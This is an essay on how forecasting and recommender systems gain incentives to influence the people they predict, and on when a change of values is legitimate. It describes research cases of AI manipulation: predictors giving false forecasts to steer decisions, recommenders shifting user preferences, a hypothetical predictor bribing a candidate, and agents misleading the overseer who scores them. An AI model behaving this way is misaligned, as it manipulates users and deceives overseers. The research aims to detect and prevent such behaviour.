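In their design, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the Oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators give the Oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before reading its answer. The Oracle gets no reward when its answer could affect people, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

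The music school could remove the program's incentive to influence pupils by sealing its forecast in a few randomly chosen years and scoring only those. The program would learn to predict 30%, the share of pupils who go on when the forecast is sealed. In the other years, the school would publish that figure, which would still influence pupils. 35% of them would go on, so the forecast would be 5 points too low.

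Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in an experiment with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. For that company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but stayed well above zero when they were public.

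Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. The Oracle learns only from hidden answers, so hiding more of them gives it more training data but leaves people fewer forecasts to use. Each question must have an answer that the automatic system can check. If a hospital asks whether a treatment works and the answer is hidden, somebody must still test the treatment. The hospital must not ask a second Oracle the same question and read its answer, because the first Oracle would then be predicting a world in which people act on the second one's forecast.

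People who want warnings may want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes for predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. It also describes a variant in which the answers are hidden only within the world model the system uses for planning, so the operators don't have to withhold real answers. The forecast then depends on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads the forecast.

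### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson begins with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be true, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which cuts the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest loss is 70%, the highest forecast at which the unit withholds extra care.

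The unit could ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts like these can be true where a single forecast can't, provided that the condition captures every way the forecast affects the outcome. But a predictor scored on accuracy can then use a false forecast to steer the unit toward the option whose outcome is easier to predict. If it truthfully predicts a 20% risk with extra care, the unit gives the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it falsely predicts a risk above 90% with extra care, the unit withholds the care, and the true forecast of 90% without extra care has an expected loss of only 0.09. The false forecast is never tested, because the extra care isn't given. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always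 takes the option that looks best.

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and subtract from each one's score the average score of the others. Whatever one gains, the others lose, which makes the contest zero-sum. With two predictors, A and B, and the Brier score, the expected difference in their losses is

(p_A − q)² − (p_B − q)²

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) drops out because both predictors face the same patients. Neither predictor can now gain an advantage by making the outcome easier or harder to predict.

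If both predictors claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care, they tie at zero. Suppose A instead reports the true 20%, and the unit goes by the more favourable forecast for each option. The unit then gives the care, and A's loss is 0.16 while B's is about 0.72, so A wins by 0.56. Hudson proved that if all predictors have the same information, every equilibrium of this contest leads to the best action and an honest forecast for it. He also proved that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones have this property. He concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

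He tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without the contest became less accurate across all actions but more accurate about whichever action the simulated user chose, because they influenced the choice. The user's benefit stopped growing early. With the contest, accuracy and benefit both rose. Training on the contest could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

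The assumption that the predictors share information is important. A predictor that knows nothing and always answers 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting this constant doesn't change a better-informed rival's incentives, so the rival could again gain by lying about the extra care. Two copies of one model would share their information, and in the experiments slight differences between predictions did no harm. Users must also describe their options in enough detail. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could still steer her to a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal.

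One reader of Hudson's work raised a different objection. A predictor in a contest may have an incentive to change the world in a way that its rivals don't expect. If everyone else predicts that Bob will win the presidency, it could bribe Bob to withdraw and then bet on Alice. Hudson agreed that a predictor with other means of influence could do this, but replied that predictive models can, by default, only make predictions. This is a good answer for a program that prints two probabilities for an intensive care unit, but a weaker one for a forecasting firm with staff and money or an AI system that can also send messages, since the contest would reward either of them for surprising its rivals.

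## A click predictor that can change its own audience

The music school's second program chose its forecast by working out how pupils would react. Most click predictors don't do this. They adjust to the latest clicks, and their engineers usually assume that the predictions don't change the audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that when this assumption is false, a learner that normally ignores its influence on people can start to exploit it after a change in the training method, even if its measure of success stays the same.

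Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. For a news site's recommender, the data are the readers and their clicks. If the site recommends inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave, and those who stay may become more interested in the topics the site keeps showing them. Both changes can make clicks easier to predict. Such a shift can also be welcome. For example, a collision-warning system changes its own data by helping drivers brake in time to avoid crashes.

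### Hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often run together when they say a system has an incentive:

- An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and absent if it wouldn't.
- A present incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
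- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually ends up behaving that way.

Suppose a news site has some readers who click on almost anything and others who only read about gardening. The recommender would be more accurate if the first group, whose clicks are harder to predict, left the site, so there is an incentive to drive them away. A myopic recommender's training doesn't account for who visits next month, so the incentive stays hidden. If the engineers choose between several recommenders after a month's trial, as the firm in the first section did, they may keep one that is accurate because it drove those readers away. Choosing this way reveals the incentive. The recommenders might still not pursue it, for example because it's too hard to learn which articles put those readers off.

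Engineers often hide incentives on purpose. A model would do better on a test if it memorised the answers, so engineers keep the answers out of its training data. The incentive is still there, but training can't teach the model to respond to it.

A recommender's influence on its readers is incentivised, in the earlier sense, only if the incentive is revealed. If a recommender with a hidden incentive drives readers away, the loss of those readers is an accidental side effect, even if the recommender's accuracy rises.

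### A prediction test with a way to cheat

Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests in which a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. In one, the learner guesses two numbers, A and B, at every step, and its loss is its squared error. Both numbers are random and average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the learner guesses more than 0.5 for A, B is exactly zero at the next step.

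Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A learner that always guesses zero has an average loss of 1 on A and 1 on B, or 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just above 0.5 for A has an average loss of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on A. It has no loss on B, because B is now always zero, so its total is about 1.25 per step. Each high guess adds about 0.25 to the loss immediately and reduces the loss at the next step by 1. A recommender would do the same thing if it showed a reader a slightly worse article today that made her easier to predict tomorrow.

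A myopic learner doesn't find this exploit. After each step, ordinary training moves each guess in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that step. If the guess for A is g, its average loss is 1 + g², which is lowest at zero, so training moves g towards zero. The loss on B depends on the previous guess for A, which the learner can no longer change, so training doesn't account for the reduction in B's loss. Noise may occasionally push the guess for A above 0.5, which lowers the next loss on B, but training still moves the guess back down. In the experiments, learners trained this way passed the test.

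### Adding competition between learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as how far a model adjusts after each error. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies the copies' settings. In the prediction test, it ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of each interval.

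A learner whose guess for A has drifted above 0.5 now has an average loss of about 1.25, compared with 2 for an honest learner. It is therefore more likely to be copied, and its copies start with the same high guess. Each learner's training still pulls the guess towards zero, but the selection pushes it up again. Large populations trained this way often failed the test. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain a learner with a high guess, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

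In another test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more in the current round but loses it a full point in the next, so always defecting averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. A myopic agent should defect, and ordinary myopic agents did, but many trained with population-based training cooperated. Cooperation was unwanted in this test because it meant accepting a loss now to improve later conditions, which the designers had tried to rule out.

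Agents cooperated even when the computer compared them after every round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, which raises its current score. If one agent among cooperators starts to defect, it gains half a point once, and the computer may copy it. In the next round, the defector's earlier defection lowers its score to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0.

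Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect without any competition. They used Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it estimated each action's reward mostly from rounds that followed the same action. This made cooperating look better for the current round than it was. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated. This happened only when the researchers arranged the starting conditions. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a learner set up to be myopic can fail to be, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

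They also tested a remedy called context swapping. Each learner has its own copy of the environment, and the learners swap copies after every step. A learner that guesses above 0.5 for A still takes the 0.25 penalty, but another learner benefits from the predictable B. Selection then does little to favour the learner that took the penalty. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. However, when the population was small and the computer made its comparisons after every round, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

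### Simulated news readers

For a case closer to a real platform, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, and she is more likely to come from a type that is more loyal to the site. The recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article according to her interests. Her type's interest in the top article's topic then always increases, and its interest in other topics shrinks to compensate. The type's loyalty also changes, depending on how much it likes the top article.

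The recommenders were small neural networks that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training, which selected recommenders for accuracy, and 20 matching trials without it. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the readership changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

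The researchers built the shift into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real readers change. The relevant result is how much more the simulated readers changed under selection. This difference is hard to interpret, because a more accurate recommender shows readers their favourite topics more often, which strengthens those interests even if the recommender has no incentive to strengthen them. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection had changed their audience more, which suggests that more of their accuracy came from changing it. At low accuracy they had changed it less. The pattern held only if the reader types were about equally common at the start and the mix of reader types changed faster than readers' interests.

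Context swapping failed here. In the simple tests, every copy of the environment follows the same rule, so the best honest answer is the same everywhere. The simulated audiences start out identical but grow apart as different recommenders influence them. One copy may end up with mostly sports fans and another with mostly cooks, so a recommender that moves between them has to relearn its audience. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and made no significant difference to the shift when there was.

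Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran a version of the simulation 100 times and found that swapping, though designed to weaken the incentive to influence readers, could increase the influence. Swapping slowed learning at first, so readers' interests changed less. But learning from many audiences also kept the networks from fitting any one of them too closely, which eventually made the networks more accurate. The networks then showed readers the same favourite topics more often, and interests ended up shifting further than they did without swapping.

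### Tracing the path from a post to a click

It would be useful to know whether a system has an incentive to influence people before anyone trains it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram marks the system's decision and its reward, which they call utility. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, the arrows are:

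- from the reader's original opinions to the system's model of them, and from that model to the choice of posts
- from the choice of posts to the reader's later opinions, which also depend on her original ones
- from the choice of posts and the reader's later opinions to her clicks, which are the reward.

The system can have an instrumental control incentive over something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here a path runs from the posts through the reader's later opinions to her clicks, so the system may gain by changing those opinions. It has no such incentive over her original opinions, which affect her clicks, because she held them before she saw the posts and so no arrow leads from the posts to them.

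The formal definition isolates the part of the reward that passes through the reader's opinions. Let U be the number of clicks, X the reader's later opinions, and d some alternative choice of posts. U(X_d) is the number of clicks if the system shows the posts it would have chosen anyway, but the reader has the opinions she would have formed after seeing d. There is an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal way of choosing posts, some d gives

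E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where E is the average given what the system knows when it chooses. If changing only her opinions would make no difference to expected clicks, the system has nothing to gain by controlling them.

This idea developed over several papers. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) included outcomes that an agent would benefit from but couldn't bring about. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) restricted the definition to things the agent's decision can affect.

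A reader of the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gave an example of the path's effect. A system picks a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves as soon as she declines to click on one. She has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post she sees. She has only a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. On average, five cat posts get 0.97 clicks and five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2, so a system rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas.

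Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that the original user would have made, as predicted by a separately trained model. Changes in her opinions then no longer affect the reward. Since the original user would have a 40% chance of clicking on each panda post, five of them are now worth only 0.66 clicks, and cat posts earn more reward. The system has no reason to give up clicks now to make her fond of pandas.

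The separate model must describe the original user. If engineers train it on the clicks of people who have already seen several panda posts, it will include the effect the engineers wanted to leave out. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on the clicks of people who each saw only one post. The same forum reader objected that this would leave much less usable data and might lead to much worse recommendations.

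### Where the diagram can mislead

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who wrote the forum post, raised a deeper objection. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent, and she loses. If the opponent has an ordinary sword, she buys one like it. If he has a flashy sword that costs more and works no better, she concludes that it is the key to winning and buys one. The designers could reward the matching system based on what she would buy if her opinion of the swords had not changed. Matching her with the opponent who has the flashy sword would then earn no extra reward, provided that everything else she has learned is separate from that opinion.

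But what she learned from the match may overlap with her opinion. She may remember losing to the flashy sword, for example, and if the calculation resets her opinion but not that memory, it may still predict that she will buy the expensive sword. Armstrong and Gorman argued that a system can then learn to act as if it were manipulating her opinion, even though the diagram contains no incentive to do so. The researchers behind the diagrams accepted that side effects were still possible, and added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to show that it covers only influence that serves as a means. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the method wouldn't do what it was meant to do.

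The results of Krueger and colleagues point to a different weakness. In the prediction test, an arrow runs from the guess for A to the next value of B, and another runs from there to the loss at the next step. A myopic learner's reward includes only the current loss, so the diagram has no path from the guess to the reward through the next value of B. With population-based training over a longer interval, the reward comes at the end of the interval, so there is a path. The diagram predicts the results correctly in both cases. But some Q-learning agents cooperated even though their reward covered only the current round and no path existed. The path criterion describes the best possible behaviour under the stated objective, which those agents hadn't learned, so engineers who rely on the diagram alone could miss such behaviour.

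The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is or which influences are acceptable. An arrow from posts to opinions looks the same whether the posts contain careful arguments or scare stories. Ward, Everitt and Benthall wrote in a later post that recommenders typically learn to influence users by any means, including covert ones such as appeals to bias and emotion. One reader doubted that anyone could define "covert" objectively, since almost any content will appeal to somebody's biases.

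### Ignoring the reward that comes through a person's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea of cutting a path to systems that make a sequence of decisions. They call something delicate if it is easy to harm on purpose and its proper state is hard to specify. Their main example is readers' preferences. To reward the recommender for giving readers good preferences, a designer would first have to decide which preferences are good. A path-specific objective avoids that decision by counting only the reward that doesn't pass through the delicate thing.

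In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way is worth 10 points, but a person is standing on it. The long way is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains the robot nothing and it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, so it can still respond to a change that it had no reason to cause.

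A recommender trained like this would behave similarly. If a friend gets a reader interested in pandas, the recommender can start showing her panda posts. But when it compares possible recommendations, it gets no credit for clicks that depend on its having changed her interests.

To calculate the objective, the designers need an estimate of how her preferences would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues tried three:

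- They simulated readers who received random recommendations.
- They assumed a simple rule, in which each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with her at every step.
- They kept her preferences fixed at their starting point.

All three reduced the change in interests in the news simulation by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty to the site changed about as much as before. The researchers intended this, because they had decided that a recommender may build loyalty through good service but may not try to change what readers like.

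This comparison is better evidence of an incentive than the original one. The recommenders still competed, but the competition no longer rewarded them for changing readers' interests, and those interests changed less. Much of the change remained without that incentive. This remaining influence was accidental. Readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and even recommendations chosen at random shifted their interests somewhat.

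Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate thing is also stable, so that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they note that if the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to radicalise her, a system that only looks for interesting articles will radicalise her without any incentive to do so. Stability is hard to prove, and it was absent in the news simulation.

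The method also requires a correct causal diagram and some way to measure preferences. Beyond a single step, no experiment can determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions. The designers would have to know how a reader would respond to one series of recommendations if her preferences had developed as though she had received another, and nobody can observe the same reader in both situations. They can calculate this in a simulation because they wrote its rules, but on a real platform they would have to estimate it. Somebody must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

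None of this would stop readers' preferences from changing. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences is different from one with an incentive to preserve them, and often better, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A recommender rewarded for keeping readers' preferences the same would produce the lock-in that Ammann warned about.

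### What later work adds about myopic training

Later research supports the link between training and influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that training recommenders over long horizons gives them a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the path criterion to analyse a myopic method for training AI agents, including language models. It proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while the myopic method limits that incentive to the current step.

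In their method, an overseer scores each action by how useful she expects it to be later, so the agent can learn to plan ahead without receiving any reward from later steps. Her score must not depend on what the action led to. When it did, agents could again learn to exploit the reward over several steps, even though the training was still myopic. As with population-based training, information about later effects had entered through another part of the procedure.

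Myopic training still leaves some incentives in place. The overseer's score is part of the current step's reward, so an agent can still gain by misleading her about whether its action is a good idea. A chatbot can gain approval in a single reply by agreeing with what the user already believes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues claim only that their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model could still act on a tendency to influence people that it acquired in some other way.

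## Three people who come to love jazz: what makes a change of values illegitimate

Engineers can sometimes remove a recommender's incentive to change its readers, but they still need a way to tell which changes a reader could rightly complain about. Ammann approaches this problem by comparing three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel goes to a concert with a friend who loves jazz, and he is so bored that he sleeps through parts of it. Still, he has an inkling that the music contains something valuable he can't yet hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to pay attention, but eventually he loves jazz as much as his friend does.

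Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make all its members appreciate jazz.

Finley has no particular view of jazz. A recommender shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

Ammann expects most people to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of an institution. A legitimate change of values can still be a change for the worse, just as a government that came to power by proper procedures can still govern badly.

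Ammann judges a change by how far the person determined it and how far they could slow, halt or redirect it along the way, which she calls course-correction. Daniel chose each concert and could have stopped at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first few meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to direct what followed. Finley was less active than Daniel, and recommendation platforms can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. But a feed of videos weakens a person's control far less than drugs and coercion do. Ammann concludes that Finley's change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

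In her essay on performative predictors, she takes a stricter view and counts changes of values as illegitimate when a firm causes them by steering its users, because the users took no meaningful part in the change and the platform's ordering of their options reduced their ability to correct course. That description could fit Finley too. Whether Finley's change was illegitimate seems to depend on facts that the story leaves out, such as whether Finley noticed how many of the videos were about jazz and could easily have turned them off.

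One reader of Ammann's essay thought the cult was a poor example. He claimed, without giving a source, that cults are bad at keeping their members. He also pointed out that people take on new values whenever they join a social group. They pretend to hold the group's values at first and later hold them sincerely, which he considered fine. Ammann's standard can explain why joining a choir, for example, is usually fine. A singer who starts to care about sacred music can still miss rehearsals, keep her other friends and leave. If most cult members can leave as easily, the average cult is less harmful than Elsa's, but that doesn't make Elsa's own change of values legitimate.

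### Whose values to judge by

A person uses her values to judge whether she is better off. Coming to love jazz changed those values, so it is difficult to decide whether the change was legitimate by asking whether it made each person better off.

Suppose Daniel currently gives an evening of jazz 2 points and an evening at the cinema 6. After his weeks of listening, he will give jazz 9 and still give the cinema 6, so he will spend his free evenings at concerts. Compared with the cinema, each of those evenings is a loss of 4 points by his present values but a gain of 3 by his later ones. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose the option with the highest value on average, given how likely each outcome is. The theory doesn't specify which set of values Daniel should use. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) write in *Preference Change* that decision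 theory assumed for most of its history that preferences stay the same. Ammann notes that under this theory any change of values looks like a mistake or a misfortune.

The philosopher L. A. Paul identified a further difficulty in her work on transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes her core preferences and goals. Becoming a parent is a common example. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know beforehand how much she will value being a parent, just as Daniel can't know that he will one day give jazz 9 points. Ammann reads Paul as saying that transformative experiences are irrational, or outside the scope of rationality, but that people have them anyway.

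The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that a person can change her values rationally. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a paradox adapted from Galen Strawson. If Daniel's new values follow from his old ones, he is only working out what his old values already implied. If they contradict his old values or have nothing to do with them, the change is not his own doing. Callard's solution is that Daniel's early efforts can depend on the value he is trying to reach, and make sense as steps towards it.

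Callard calls this process aspiration. An aspirant acts on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's inkling is a reason of this kind. He can't yet say what is good about jazz, but he has enough of an idea to go to another concert, so the effort to acquire the new taste is his own.

Ammann can use aspiration to explain what is right about Daniel's change without deciding between his old and new values. Aspiration also complicates Finley's case. Finley had no inkling of jazz's value at the start, but might have got one from the third video. After that, Finley's concerts and books could have been the same kind of effort as Daniel's. A recommender that introduces someone to jazz and then leaves her to explore it has done roughly what Daniel's friend did. One that keeps filling the screen with jazz gives her less opportunity to find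 out whether she would have pursued it herself.

### Whether basic values ever change

Another of Ammann's readers rejected the premise that people's real values ought to change. He distinguished terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are means to something else. He argued that we don't want our terminal values to change, and that Ammann describes changes in instrumental ones.

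Ammann considers a similar argument in her essay on malleability. Someone who likes chocolate and thinks there is some in a yellow box will value the box. If she learns the box is empty, she will lose interest in it but still like chocolate as much as before. Daniel might likewise have wanted pleasure all along and merely discovered that jazz provides it.

Ammann replies that anyone can explain any change this way. Love of chocolate explains the interest in the box, love of tasty food explains the love of chocolate, and a desire for pleasure explains the love of tasty food. Because this kind of explanation fits every possible change, it can't be used to predict a particular one. Knowing that Daniel wants pleasure wouldn't have helped anyone guess that he would come to love jazz. She adds that such abstract talk makes it harder for people to reason together about what they value. A friend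 who describes what she finds marvellous in a poem may inspire someone to read poetry, but a friend who calls poetry an effective way of getting pleasure probably won't. Ammann accepts a weaker version of the objection, in which some values, such as not wanting to go hungry, are more deeply rooted than others and change less often.

A defender of fixed values could also say that adult values are already present in childhood and merely unfold. Ammann answers with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or may conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If upbringing and experience decide which, the child's early feelings did not contain the adult's values. For Ammann, a genuine change of values must show in how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been possible for the change to go differently. A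 person who acts against her values at gunpoint has not changed them. A genuine change can replace an old value, add a new one or refine an existing one. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think that it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

The reader who defended terminal values also suggested that the fixed values might be "meta-values" about how all the others should change. This is hard to refute, but accepting it means accepting much of what Ammann needs. If Elsa has a fixed standard for how her tastes may change, we can still sensibly ask whether the cult met it.

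A commenter on Ammann's *Premise one* proposed settling the matter by polling people at various ages. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) shows why this would be difficult. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

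Some participants came to rely on fewer features over time, while others' choices varied without a clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues call changes legitimate if they come from more exposure and reflection, and arbitrary if they come from tiredness or wandering attention. Polls taken decades apart would pick up both kinds of change. An arbitrary change also differs from an illegitimate one in Ammann's sense, since nobody has wronged a person whose answer changed because she was tired. Ammann says her two categories may not cover every case.

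Experiments with chatbots don't settle the dispute either. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues that found effects after two weeks, chatbots pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements. The researchers measured how immoral people thought an act was and how severely they would punish it. They call the result a change in "core moral values", but the effect was specific to a domain, so participants may have changed their view of certain acts while keeping their general moral standards. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted how people prioritised their values towards a personal focus, but someone who temporarily reorders the same values has not clearly gained or lost any.

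Ammann's account of legitimacy may not depend on whether Elsa values jazz for its own sake. Even if her love of jazz turned out to be only a means to pleasure, it would still matter to her, and she could still object to the drugs that produced it.

### Approving of the result

Philosophers have several other standards for when a desire or value is a person's own. Most come from theories of autonomy (roughly, self-government). Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written at length about what changing values mean for rational choice, but little about what they mean for autonomy.

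Harry Frankfurt's account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Roughly, a desire is her own if she wants it to move her to act. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people who wish they did not have the sexist or racist instincts they have.

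Daniel is glad that he loves jazz, so his new taste meets Frankfurt's standard. Elsa's might too, because a thorough cult would teach her both to love jazz and to be grateful that she does. She could then approve of her taste as sincerely as Daniel does of his, and we couldn't tell them apart by looking only at what they now want and approve of.

The same weakness affects attempts to measure harmful influence in conversations with AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives rules for judging whether an AI system has distorted a user's values. Under these rules, a change is genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. Her values also don't count as distorted if she changes her moral position because the AI corrected a factual mistake, or if she regrets an action only because it turned out badly.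 Requiring reflection is stricter than requiring only approval, but a persuasive system might also make a user feel that a new view is her own, and most users of the biased writing assistants had found the suggestions balanced.

### Accepting how it happened

On John Christman's account, autonomy also depends on the history of a value. Roughly, a value is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. If Elsa learned exactly what the drugs had done, she might no longer regard her love of jazz as hers, whereas Daniel could recall every step of his change without discomfort.

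On Christman's account, a history like Finley's could be acceptable to one person and not to another. One person might not mind and say that a good radio station would have had the same effect. Another might feel used on learning that the platform promoted jazz because jazz fans sit through more advertisements.

The reflection must itself be free of distortion. Otherwise, Elsa could read a full record of her treatment while still under the cult's influence and approve of all of it. But applying this condition requires deciding which influences distort reflection, which is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

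Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) draw on Christman's work in *Autonomy by Design*, a study of AI systems that help people make decisions. They describe autonomy as requiring both skills, such as planning and self-control, and values that are truly one's own. They worry that an AI system may shift a person's values without her noticing, and that this can happen in one area of life while she remains autonomous in others. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic system for years might start to care more about what the system measures and less about a patient's comfort. But they don't object to every loss of autonomy. A programmer who can no longer write some code alone may be no worse off if she writes better code with an assistant.

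In a critique published in 2025, Aboodi argued that an inauthentic shift of values is a problem only if manipulation caused it, and that concern about authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* replies that alienation from one's own identity is a problem AI designers should take into account. It adds that language models tend to reflect American values, so the concern is greater for people from other cultures. Aboodi's position would make Finley's case simple, because without manipulation there would be nothing to complain about. It would be less convincing for someone who discovers that years of AI advice have given her priorities her family and friends don't recognise, even if nobody tried to manipulate her.

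### Knowing about the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. This definition would explain what is wrong with Elsa's change if the cult concealed its methods.

But the cult could have locked her in a room and told her it would drug her until she loved jazz. This influence would be completely open and at least as bad. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat coercion as a separate wrong, so openness alone does not make a change legitimate.

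Hidden influence is also common in innocent cases. People pick up tastes from their friends without noticing, and few would object if they found out. Finley knows that a recommender chose the videos but probably not why it chose them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as hidden influence.

Franklin and colleagues cite a related argument by Colburn (2011) that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because the person can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. But knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it, since warning users of the biased writing assistants did not protect them.

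### Asking what changes the person wants

Franklin and colleagues propose looking at the preferences people have about their own preferences. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, such as wanting to enjoy exercise. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Someone who wants to enjoy exercise may not want hypnosis to cause it.

Daniel wanted to love jazz and was happy to get there by listening. Elsa may have wanted to love jazz too, perhaps because she admired the cult's musicians, but she probably did not want drugs to make her love it. Finley may never have thought about it. If Finley opened the app and asked for something new, that would be a form of consent. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders should learn their users' meta-preferences about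 changes to their preferences. It opposes preventing all such changes, because users often consent to them.

This standard fits the jazz cases well but shares some of the difficulties of Frankfurt's. A feed could make Finley more willing to let feeds choose Finley's tastes, and its influence would then satisfy a meta-preference that the feed itself had created. Consent can also come too early to cover the whole change. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often precedes and causes a new preference, so a person may agree to try something without agreeing to become someone who wants it.

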